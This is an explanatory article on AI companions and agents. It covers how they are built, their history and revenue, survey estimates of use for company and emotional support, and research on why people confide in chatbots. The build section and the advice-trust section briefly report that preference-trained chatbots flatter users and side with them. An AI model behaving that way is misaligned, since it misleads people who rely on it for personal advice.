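# AI companions and digital agents in social life

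## What are AI companions and digital agents?

An AI companion is an artificial intelligence system that someone uses for company, emotional support or a personal relationship. Most are chatbots, programs that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) distinguishes them from other chatbots by the role they offer, which may be friend, mentor, relative or lover. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages, posting or buying, rather than only answering its user. One product can be both, and this is becoming more common as developers give companions tools they first made for agents.

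### The kinds of system

Companion apps are the easiest to recognise, because their makers build and market them for relationships. Replika gives each user a single character with an animated body and a room to live in, while Character.AI offers a large catalogue of characters. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, describes characters based on real people, fiction or the user's own invention. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully" among the characters on Character.AI.

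General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do many jobs, and company is one that users have largely added themselves. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, describe how: the user gives the assistant a persona, supplies it with memories and keeps the relationship going. In one Reddit community for people with AI partners, assistants far outrank companion apps. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) put ChatGPT's share there at 36.7%, against 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. (That is one forum, and Replika users have forums of their own, so these are not market shares.)

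AI characters also appear on platforms where people meet other people. The app Linky mixes messages from human users with messages from AI characters. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded walk-throughs of Linky and four other widely used companion apps. They could not always tell which of Linky's messages came from a human.

An agent that acts for someone involves third parties. One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues lets her companion order takeaway food once she confirms the order. Another connected hers to an email tool so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. The pen pals then deal with the agent rather than with her. Many companions cannot act for their users in this way. For example, the instructions for a voice companion in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) restrict it to conversation and rule out booking flights,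 placing orders or sending messages.

### How developers build a companion

AI companions and digital agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces a reply by repeating this prediction. Replika says its system combines in-house models, models from other companies and scripted dialogue.

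A model with only this first training continues a text plausibly but is unreliable in conversation. Developers therefore train it further on human ratings. People compare or score alternative answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. This makes the model more helpful and more agreeable, sometimes too agreeable. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) cites earlier research in which such models tended to produce whatever the user wanted to hear.

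The persona is a written description of the character that the program places before the conversation. The developer of the voice companion just mentioned asks for a "warm, witty" character that resembles a friend but admits to being an AI, and bans emoji, lists and stage directions because speech software will read every word aloud. Users often write part of the persona, and Nomi has free-text fields for this. Paradot's characters come with a job, a home city and an age. The persona doesn't change the underlying model, so the same model can serve as a tutor in one product and a boyfriend in another.

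Memory takes more engineering, because the model retains nothing from one reply to the next. The program has to send it the relevant history every time, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores session summaries, records of particular episodes and a running profile of the user. Companions given this material scored 11.4% higher on emotional intelligence than those given the entire raw history, although a language model did the scoring and the system's developers ran the test.

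Systems vary a good deal in what they store in memory. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source systems and components without running them. GAIA, an assistant, accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about the user. Miru, a companion, also stores model-generated impressions that the user never confirmed and that may be wrong. Some of the instructions that accompany these memory stores are odd. For example, a prompt in *AUGUSTUS* (2025) describes the model's ability to edit its memory as "a key part of what makes you a sentient person".

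Speech software and an animated figure give the user a voice to hear and a character to see. A timer lets the program message the user first. Replika advertises check-ins "when it matters, not just when you open the app". In dylan-heartbeat, an open-source add-on that Feng and colleagues examined, the model runs after a period of silence, and its output goes straight to the user's phone unless it contains an explicit marker for doing nothing.

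### One message, followed through

Ikeda and Ishikawa documented a companion called Lita in unusual detail. Nine of their colleagues used it for about a month on Slack, a workplace chat service. Suppose a user of such a system writes on Monday evening that a job interview went badly.

1. The program gathers its materials. These include the persona (in Lita's case a casual child of upper-primary-school age who replies in one or two sentences), the last 20 turns of the chat, and a store of up to 100 facts about this user. There are also observations about the user's habits, and up to eight first-person notes that Lita has supposedly made about itself.
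2. The program joins the relevant pieces into one text and sends it to the model. The model generates a sympathetic reply in the child's voice, perhaps with a reference to last week's nerves.
3. The program updates its stores. The interview becomes a fact. A new observation, say that the user worries about work in the evenings, starts with a confidence score of 0.3. By design, a later match raises the score by 0.1 and a contradiction lowers it by 0.15.
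4. A timer runs every three minutes. It picks a trigger (the recent conversation, a memory or a "self-thought"), and the model drafts an unprompted message. A second call to a model checks the draft, under instructions to hold it back when in doubt. On Tuesday one gets through, and it asks whether the user has heard anything more.

A timer in the program ran and some stored text went back into the model, but to the user it looks as though somebody remembered the interview and was still thinking about it the next day. The continuity comes from the files and the software that selects from them, so a company can change a companion's apparent character by replacing the underlying model. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) cites research finding that such updates to Replika and another app, Soulmate AI, caused users serious distress.

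Users can also believe a companion is doing more than its software actually does. When Ikeda and Ishikawa audited Lita's records, they found that two of its three long-term memory layers had never accumulated anything as designed, because the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, which Japanese text does not have. The store of facts did work, and participants rated Lita's recall of earlier conversations at 66.7% of the scale. But they also rated "understood my interests" at the midpoint, although the store behind that ability had discarded 73.6% of its observations. They did not overrate Lita on everything, and gave "felt that Lita understood me" only 24.1%. The study had nine participants, all colleagues, and no comparison version, so it shows that users can misjudge how a companion's software is working but not how often they do.

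Knowing how a companion works does not necessarily dispel the impression that it has a mind. All ten women whom Feng and colleagues interviewed had built or modified their own companions. One had set a timer to start hers, and on one occasion it looked up the website of a school she had once said she regretted not attending. She knew that the timer had started it, yet she regarded the search as "something he decided at that moment". Some designs encourage this impression. Rauh and colleagues recorded that Replika has a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. On its help pages, however, the company denies that Replika is sentient and attributes any claims to the contrary to the chatbot's training for realistic responses.

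### From ELIZA to today's assistants

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA in 1966. The program matched patterns in what the user typed and turned statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. It did not understand the conversation, but some users believed it understood them. People still call this the ELIZA effect, and it is an early case of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, intentions or awareness to something that is not human. Later chatbots extended the same method, and by 1995 a program called ALICE used about 41,000 templates. Owners of the Tamagotchi, a handheld digital pet from 1996, fed and tended it even though they could not converse with it.

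Products designed for lasting relationships appeared in the 2010s. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014 with long-term emotional connection as its main design goal, and Replika followed in 2017. In April 2020, with much of the world in lockdown, Replika gained half a million downloads, its largest monthly increase until then, according to Rauh and colleagues.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 introduced the public to far more fluent chatbots, and Character.AI's app appeared the next year. The number of companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025. Appetizer Mobile (2025) reported that 128 of those came out in 2025. By then, Character.AI's founders had moved to Google with about 30 employees, and a new chief executive had been appointed in August 2024, according to Contrary Research's *Character.AI*.

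Companions and assistants have since become harder to tell apart. Replika now connects to a user's other apps and searches the internet, as an assistant would. Feng and colleagues found the same memory stores and timers in both kinds of system, but with different settings. Assistants mostly used the time between conversations to tidy records and follow up on tasks, while several companions used it to write about their own supposed day.

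### How the products earn money

Subscriptions are the most visible source of income, and what they include varies by product. Paying Replika users can set the relationship to "Romantic Partner", exchange voice messages and see unblurred romantic selfies. App Pricing Lab, which tracks prices in Apple's store, listed Replika's monthly plans at $7.99 and $14.99 in March 2026. Chat is free at Character.AI, and Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* describes the $9.99 monthly plan as mostly a way to make the service more convenient, with faster replies and priority access. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month and includes higher limits and more features for all kinds of work, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus*.

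Companion apps also borrow from mobile games. Replika sells packs of "gems" for $0.99 to $19.99, which users can spend on clothes, room settings and personality traits, as Hwb explains. It also gives daily rewards for opening the app, with a secret gift on the seventh day. Rauh and colleagues found in-app currencies in all five apps they examined. They also found a gambling mechanism in Linky, where users spend the currency on randomly drawn cards.

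Advertising is the newest source of revenue for the big assistants. HiWaifu, one of the five companion apps, already played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI planned to place ads below ChatGPT's answers for free users and subscribers to its $8 Go plan in the United States. By the end of August, the ad business had reached $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), though this is a monthly figure multiplied by twelve, according to Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access*. By October, the business covered 89 countries. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad software runs separately from the system that generates replies but searches for ads based on the conversation.

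Companion apps make far less money than assistant apps. Appetizer Mobile estimates that companion apps took in $82 million in the first half of 2025 and were on track for a little over $120 million for the year. Assistant apps took in $4.33 billion in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI, social apps drive non-gaming app revenues past gaming in 2025*. It is unknown how much of the assistant app revenue comes from people who use an assistant for company.

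### What different studies can show

Research on the effects of these products relies mainly on three designs. A one-time survey asks many people the same questions. If the sample resembles the population, the survey can show how common a habit is and who has it. But if companion users are lonelier than other people, the survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to the companion or the companion made them lonelier. A longitudinal study measures the same people more than once, so it can show which change came first, though something else may have caused both. For example, a divorce can make someone lonelier and lead them to a chatbot in the same month. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning people at random, for example to talk to a companion or keep a diary for four weeks. The groups are alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end that is too large to be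 chance is due to the assignment. However, the result applies only to that product, comparison and length of time, and to people willing to be assigned at random. Researchers are also unlikely to run trials of companion relationships that last for years.

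## How many people use AI for company or emotional support?

About 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. They are a good starting point because the questions were fairly narrow and the sample represents all adults, including those who never use chatbots. Other published figures range from under 1% to 72%, mostly because researchers counted different things, and much of that variation disappears when the figures are compared on the same basis.

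### Surveys of adults

Pew asked adults whether they ever use chatbots, and 49% said yes. Of those users, 20% said they use them for emotional support or advice and 8% for companionship, or 10% and 4% of all adults. The emotional support figure can therefore be reported as one in five or one in ten, depending on whether it is a share of chatbot users or of all adults.

Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, give a much larger number. In their survey for Elon University in May 2026, they classed 27% of internet-using American adults as "companion users". To qualify, a person had to have used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

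- asking for advice on personal matters
- discussing feelings or things on their mind
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- companionship when lonely
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat
- amusing or entertaining themselves

The last purpose, entertainment, makes a big difference. Two thirds of the companion users (66%) had used AI to entertain themselves, and someone who only asked ChatGPT for limericks would count as one. Pew asked about fun separately, and 25% of all adults said yes, so its figure would also have been at least 25% under Elon's definition.

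Elon's results for single purposes are closer to what most people would mean by company or emotional support. Among companion users, 32% had discussed their feelings with AI and 20% had turned to it when lonely. Since companion users made up 27% of internet-using adults, those shares equal about 9% and 5% of that group, compared with Pew's 10% and 4%. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the wording differs and Pew's sample also represents people who are offline. But the two surveys used different panels three months apart, and their results are within about a point of each other, which is decent evidence that the narrow figures are roughly right.

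It is harder to say how many of Elon's 27% used companions for something more personal than amusement. The most common of the other six purposes was personal advice, which 38% of companion users picked, so the share is at least about 10% of internet-using adults. It could be well above that, because some people will have picked other purposes but not advice.

Rainie and Husser asked only companion users, who made up 27% of internet-using adults, "Do you consider AI to be a friend?", and 31% said yes. That is about 8% of all internet-using adults (0.31 × 0.27 = 0.084), if everyone outside the group is counted as a "no". Reporting that a third of Americans have an AI friend would overstate the share by a factor of about four.

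Even the 8% depends on how the question was asked. Near the start of the questionnaire, the same people chose between three descriptions of their relationship with AI. About 45% called it just a tool, 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes have friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become "somewhat like a friend or confidante". That last group is about 5% of internet-using adults. The yes-or-no question that produced the 8% came 66th, after dozens of items on whether AI understands people, cares about them and makes them feel better, which may have nudged some people towards yes. The answer options may also have affected the result, since "mostly a tool" was not among them, though 15% chose "It's more complicated than that". Between 5% and 8% seems a fair estimate.

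### Britain, and the countries these surveys leave out

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, taken before they began a four-week experiment. Over the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for emotional support, companionship or "social interaction"; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

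The 33% is over three times Pew's figure for emotional support, and it is earlier, so growth over time can't explain the gap. The British question was broader because it combined three purposes, and "social interaction" could cover a lot of idle chat. The sample may also lean towards people who like chatbots. Kirk and colleagues describe it as representative of the census, but a census doesn't record enthusiasm for AI, and someone who dislikes chatbots is unlikely to volunteer to talk to one every weekday for a month. The British may do this more than Americans, but comparing two differently worded surveys can't establish that. The weekly figure is probably more useful for judging how many people regularly use AI this way.

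All the surveys in this section cover the United States or Britain, and their percentages shouldn't be applied to China, Japan or South Korea. People there also use different products, such as XiaoIce. In Rainie and Husser's American sample, the share who had used Doubao, a Chinese assistant, rounds to zero. Data on Asian Americans can't substitute for surveys in those countries either. Gottfried and colleagues found that 70% of Asian adults in the United States use chatbots, compared with 49% of all adults, but their estimate for Asian adults represents only English speakers.

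### Teenagers: 72% or 12%?

The most widely repeated figure in this field is that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions. It comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 conducted in April and May 2025 for Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. The survey also found that 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. A few months later, a Pew survey of 1,458 teenagers found that only 12% had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*).

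Robb and Mann asked teenagers about a type of product, AI companions, which they described as "digital friends or characters" available to chat at any time, such as Character.AI and Replika. The definition also included ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion, but not homework helpers or voice assistants that only answer questions. The 72% includes teenagers who had tried out a character from a favourite show just once.

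Many of the teenagers probably read the definition more loosely than that. In the later Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots of any kind, a smaller share than had reported using AI companions. Some may have tried a companion once and stopped, which would explain part of the gap, but a good number probably counted ordinary sessions with ChatGPT. Answers to Robb and Mann's follow-up question also suggest this, since 46% of all the teenagers said they used or viewed AI companions as a tool or program.

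The answers to that follow-up question also resolve most of the conflict with Pew. When Robb and Mann asked what the companions were for, 12% of all teenagers said emotional or mental health support, the same percentage that Pew found. Teenagers also used them to practise conversation (18%), for role-play (12%), as a friend or best friend (9%) and for romantic or flirtatious exchanges (8%). A third chose at least one of these social uses. Among those who had used a companion, the leading reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Only 6% said it helped them feel less lonely.

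Writers tend to cite the 72% figure without its definition. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers "say they use AI for companionship", although the figure includes anyone who had tried an AI companion once for any reason. Kirk and colleagues likewise cite "AI companionship usage as high as 70% among U.S. teens".

A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), reports a figure in between. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 86% use AI. Of those users, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children surveyed. This is well above Pew's 12%, even though the sample includes much younger children.

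Some of the increase may be real, as the survey took place about half a year later. But discussing a personal problem is a broader category than getting emotional support, and the survey asked how often children did it. The answer "less than once a month" accounts for 14 of the 37 points. Children who discussed their feelings with AI at least weekly made up 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all children. When asked whom they would talk to first about feelings or personal problems, 5% of all the children chose a chatbot, 32% a friend and 56% a trusted adult.

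The table gives the main results as shares of the whole population that each survey represents. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from published percentages.

| Survey | Population | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | US, 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | Ever used for emotional support or advice | 12% |
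| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems | 32%* |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same, weekly | 8% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online | Any of seven uses, past six months | 27% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online | Discussing feelings, past six months | 9%* |
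| Rainie and Husser | US adults online | When lonely, past six months | 5%* |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Companionship | 4% |

### Why chat logs give much smaller numbers

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Companies can examine the conversations themselves, and their figures look far smaller than survey figures. Anthropic, which makes Claude, searched for "affective" conversations, which it defined as personal exchanges that people enter out of emotional or psychological need, such as interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, and sexual or romantic role-play. Its main dataset was a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from free and Pro accounts, according to the analysis's appendix. Of these conversations, 2.9% were affective, and less than 0.5% were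 companionship or role-play.

The surveys count people and the logs count conversations, so these numbers don't support the claim in ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* that emotional use is rarer than people think. Suppose 100 users each have 30 conversations a month, and 2.9% of the 3,000 conversations, or 87, are emotional. If 20 of the users account for all 87, in line with Pew's 20% of chatbot users, each has about four emotional conversations that month and 26 about things like recipes, emails and code. A survey would then find that 20% of users turn to the chatbot for support, even though only about 3% of conversations in the logs are emotional.

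If everyone chats equally often, the emotional share of all conversations is the share of people who have emotional conversations multiplied by the emotional share of those people's conversations. Here that is 20% × 14.5% = 2.9%. The log figure alone doesn't show how large each factor is, which matters to anyone worried about dependence. The same 87 conversations could come from three people who talk to the chatbot about their feelings every day and use it for almost nothing else, or from 87 people who each did so once.

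University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later analysis of one million Claude conversations. About 6% of the conversations asked for personal advice. The article says this amounts to tens of thousands of people, but the figure is about 60,000 conversations, and some users will have had several. Personal advice is also a different category from the emotional use measured in the earlier analysis, and includes questions such as whether to take a job or move to a new city, so the 6% doesn't show that emotional use has doubled. More than half of the requests concerned health and wellness (27%) or careers (26%). Relationships made up 12% of the requests, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

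Counting conversations also gives a two-line question about a spreadsheet the same weight as an evening spent talking about a divorce. This probably understates companionship in particular. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported that Anthropic noticed long counselling or coaching conversations sometimes turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that. Counting messages or hours could give companionship a larger share.

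Claude's users are not typical. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of American adults use Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Among Elon's companion users, only 3% named Claude as the chatbot they use most. The 2.9% figure is good evidence that most use of Claude has nothing to do with emotional support, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT and no evidence about Replika or Character.AI.

### Who they are and what they use

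Age makes the biggest difference. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks down the February survey by age group. Among adults under 30, 20% say they get emotional support or advice from AI, compared with 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over. The shares who say they use AI for companionship are 7%, 6%, 2% and 1%, respectively.

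Older people are less likely to seek emotional support or advice from chatbots, but only partly because fewer of them use chatbots at all. Some 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. Dividing the share of each age group who seek support or advice from chatbots by the share who use them gives about 30% of users under 30 and roughly 9% of users 65 and over. Kirk and colleagues found a similar decline in Britain, where the odds of having used AI for company or support fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 55-year-old had a little over half the odds of a 25-year-old. Heavy users of AI in general were 11 times as likely to have sought these interactions.

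Among children, by contrast, using AI for emotional support becomes more common with age. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, rising to 39% at ages 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 and 17. Together, the surveys suggest that such use is most common from the late teens through the twenties, though no single survey here covers that whole range with one question.

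Differences between men and women depend on what they use AI for. Rainie and Husser class 30% of men and 24% of women as companion users, and much of this gap comes from entertainment. Their figures imply that about 22% of men and 14% of women online had used AI to amuse themselves, while 8% of men and 9% of women had discussed their feelings with it. Gottfried and colleagues similarly found women slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support.

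Surveys disagree on whether men are more likely than women to use AI for companionship. Elon's figures imply that 7% of men and 4% of women online had turned to AI when lonely, and that 3% and 1% had used it for romantic chat. Pew found no difference between men and women in using AI for companionship. Its result probably deserves more weight, because Elon's percentages are based on only about 200 people for loneliness and 90 for romantic chat. Among teenagers, McClain and colleagues found that boys and girls used chatbots for much the same things.

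McClain and colleagues found that 21% of Black teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. The survey doesn't show why. Black teenagers were also more likely than White teenagers to use chatbots for schoolwork, news and casual conversation, so part of the gap may reflect greater use of chatbots in general.

Most of these people use general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, 68% of those who had sought company or support from AI used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% used a system designed for companionship. Among companion users in Elon's survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 8% had used Character.AI, and 1% named Character.AI as their main chatbot. Pew estimates that 3% of American adults use Character.AI.

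Companion apps may still account for more of the activity than these shares suggest. Axios cites data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which companion apps averaged more than ten times as many monthly sessions per user as general assistant apps. A survey that asks whether someone has used an app in the past six months counts a person who opens it many times a day the same as a person who tried it once.

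## Why do people confide in an AI, and is their trust warranted?

Many people tell chatbots things they keep from the people around them. Rainie and Husser report that in Elon University's survey, 39% of companion users, or about one in ten internet-using American adults, said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. Among companion users, the share was 53% for the heaviest users of AI and 14% for the lightest. It was also higher among the least sociable respondents (47%) than among the most sociable (32%). Asked what they confide, respondents mentioned fights with a partner, guilt, depression and suicidal thoughts. One respondent tells the chatbot how depressed they really are but puts on "a fake smile" so that friends and family don't worry.

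Psychologists have several explanations for why people confide in an AI. The oldest recently failed an important test, but the idea that people expect a machine not to judge them has good support.

### Social habits applied to machines

According to the "Computers Are Social Actors" theory, which dates from the early 1990s, people automatically apply the rules of human conversation to computers, even if they don't believe that computers have feelings. In the best-known experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. *Mobile Health Interventions* reports that participants then rated the computer more kindly when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another one or on paper, although they denied being polite to it.

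Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated this experiment with 132 participants. In the original comparison, 20 participants gave average ratings of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. In the repeat, both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, and that chatbots could lose this effect within a generation.

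That conclusion seems too strong to draw from an experiment with a desktop computer. The original researchers deliberately removed human touches, so the machine never called itself "I" or used the participant's name. An AI companion may do both. Heyselaar also points out that people today may assume all computers share data, in which case some participants could have been polite on both machines.

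*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposed revision of the theory, in which people with long experience of talking machines develop habits specific to those machines. The revision would fit Elon's results fairly well. About 73% of companion users say they are open and honest when they chat with AI, yet 53% say the AI is not a friend.

### Disclosure and closeness

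When one person reveals something personal, the other tends to do the same, and they grow closer as this continues. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested whether this also happens with an AI. In two experiments, 492 students spent 15 minutes online exchanging answers to set questions with a partner. Some pairs made small talk, while others discussed things like their most treasured memory. The partner's answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, an older Google model playing fictional students.

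When participants believed that every partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters (an average of 4.48) than to the real people (3.85) after deep conversations. Closeness did not differ significantly after small talk. The AI's answers to the deep questions contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more, and they disclosed more in return.

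However, how much participants disclosed was not significantly linked to how close they felt. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people warm to a partner who confides in them than to the idea that confiding creates the bond. Even that support is limited, because it rests on a modest correlation (0.24) based on the answers of just six people and six AI characters. These answers were also fixed in advance, so participants came to feel close to partners who never reacted to what they wrote.

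### The expectation of not being judged

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) directly studied the choice of a confidant in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. For their first three studies, they recruited 1,951 American adults and included 1,894 in the main analysis. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and rated what it would be like to share it with an AI and with a human stranger.

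On seven-point scales, participants expected 0.79 points more emotional support from the human than from the AI, but also 1.32 points more judgement. They expected the AI to be slightly more confidential, by 0.39 points, and thought the two would give equally good advice. About two thirds then said they would rather talk to the AI. Expected support and judgement were the best predictors of that choice.

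The averages combine two groups with very different beliefs. People who chose the AI thought it was much less judgemental than a human, by 1.93 points, and almost as supportive. People who chose the human saw no difference in judgement and expected 2.24 points more support from the human. So the groups disagreed about other people as well as about AI.

In Studies 2 and 3, participants then had a five-minute text conversation about the experience. The researchers randomly assigned them either the partner they had chosen or the other one, and told them which. The AI was GPT-4o in Study 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 3. The human partner was another participant, who had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. After exclusions, 944 people who had shared an experience remained.

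People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation highest. They rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher and their own satisfaction 1.22 points higher than people who chose the AI but got a human. The differences were similar when they were compared with people who chose a human and got one. But people who chose a human and got the AI didn't rate its empathy significantly higher than people who got a human rated theirs, and they didn't enjoy the conversation significantly more either.

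The word "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong, because people who got the AI against their wishes were still more satisfied than those who talked to a human. The groups who had wanted a human were also fairly small (171 and 157 people), so the experiments could have missed a modest advantage for the AI.

It's also unclear whether choosing the AI made people rate it higher. Shi and colleagues assigned partners at random, but participants made their own choices, and those who chose the AI already thought well of it. Ratings of human partners were about the same whether or not people had asked for a human, which suggests that getting the partner they wanted wasn't what mattered. More likely, people who already like AI get more out of the same replies. A language model rated the AI as equally empathetic in conversations with people who had chosen it and people who had not.

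The human partners were a weak comparison because they were strangers doing a paid online task and wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. We can learn little from the results about how an AI compares with a close friend. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users whom they would generally rather talk to, 59% said friends or family, 11% said AI, and 27% valued both similarly.

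After talking to a human, participants rated humans 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, which is nearly as large as the gap they had initially seen between humans and AI. People may therefore be drawn to an AI largely by mistakenly expecting other people to judge them. However, the human partners were strangers instructed to be supportive, and a parent or a boss might well judge them. Participants who had wanted to talk to a human also got 0.69 points less emotional support from one than they had expected.

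The AI did better than expected on both measures, and this affected whom people wanted to confide in next. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose to tell an AI about their next significant emotional experience, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred whichever partner they had originally wanted. A fourth study, which followed ChatGPT users for a month, also found a shift towards AI, at least when the conversations could turn personal.

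### What happens when people know it is an AI

Earlier experiments found that people value a reply less once they learn that an AI wrote it. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who people believed wrote it. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either an AI or a person. The researchers then told them, truthfully or not, which had written it. Participants felt more heard by replies that the AI had written, but less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

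Wakslak said in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that participants who received truthful labels therefore felt about equally heard by the AI and the human.

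It is well established that people respond less favorably to replies they think come from an AI. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 participants across nine studies received AI-written replies and rated them as more empathetic when they thought a human had written them. Kleinert and colleagues found that students who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it than those who thought it was human (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote shorter answers. Their feeling of closeness still rose by about a point over the 15 minutes.

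The results on choice help to explain why the label matters much more in some studies than in others. Everyone in Shi and colleagues' experiments knew whether they were talking to an AI or a human. Those who had wanted the AI still rated it well above a human, but most of its advantage disappeared among those who hadn't. An average across both groups could easily be near zero, as it was in 2024. Yin and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in the smaller penalty among participants with a more positive view of AI. People who confide in an AI in everyday life have mostly chosen to, so the label probably puts them off less than these averages suggest.

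People's choices also depend on the situation. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose whether to receive a single written reply from a human or an AI, with truthful labels. They chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they did choose. The AI replies scored over 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies. The difference fell to about 0.2 points when the human replies were selected for quality, including some by trained crisis responders.

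Shi and colleagues suggest that their own participants leaned towards the AI because the possibility of being judged feels more real in a live conversation with a stranger than with a single written reply. This seems plausible, but neither group of researchers compared the two formats directly.

### Trusting the advice

Someone who confides in an AI may be trusting its advice, its goodwill or the privacy of the chat, and can trust one of these without trusting the others. In Elon's survey, 46% of companion users trust the information and advice they get from AI completely or a lot, and another 37% trust it somewhat. About two thirds of the heaviest users have a high level of trust.

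There is decent evidence that chatbots can answer written questions well. Wenger and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which medical professionals compared physicians' and an AI's answers to health questions from an online forum, without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases, and models have improved a lot since. But the professionals were rating text, and nobody checked whether the people who asked the questions got better. Doctors replying on a forum may also write less carefully than they would for their own patients.

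Personal advice is harder to check and easier to get wrong, because the model has only the user's side of the story. One respondent in Elon's survey argues with a boyfriend about how often to be intimate and writes to ChatGPT about it instead of telling friends. "The AI validates my feelings with reasoning," the respondent wrote. A friend who knew the boyfriend might have heard his version as well. Chatbots also tend to side with the user, and 35% of companion users say AI sometimes agrees with them too much.

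Feeling understood is a poor guide to whether advice is good. Yin and colleagues found that the AI made people feel heard partly by focusing on emotional support and holding back practical suggestions. Such support is often what an upset person wants, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether to leave a job.

People's trust in advice also depends on who they think is giving it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated medical advice as less reliable when it was labeled as written by an AI, though the difference was small (about 0.28 standard deviations). In Shi and colleagues' study, each of the two groups expected better advice from the partner it preferred. High trust therefore seems reasonable for answers the user can check elsewhere, but much less reasonable for a judgment about a quarrel.

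### Trusting the AI's goodwill

Among companion users, 36% agree that AI cares about their well-being, and about as many disagree. The heaviest users are much more likely to agree (53%) than the lightest (12%). Heavy use could create the belief, or people who believe it could use AI more.

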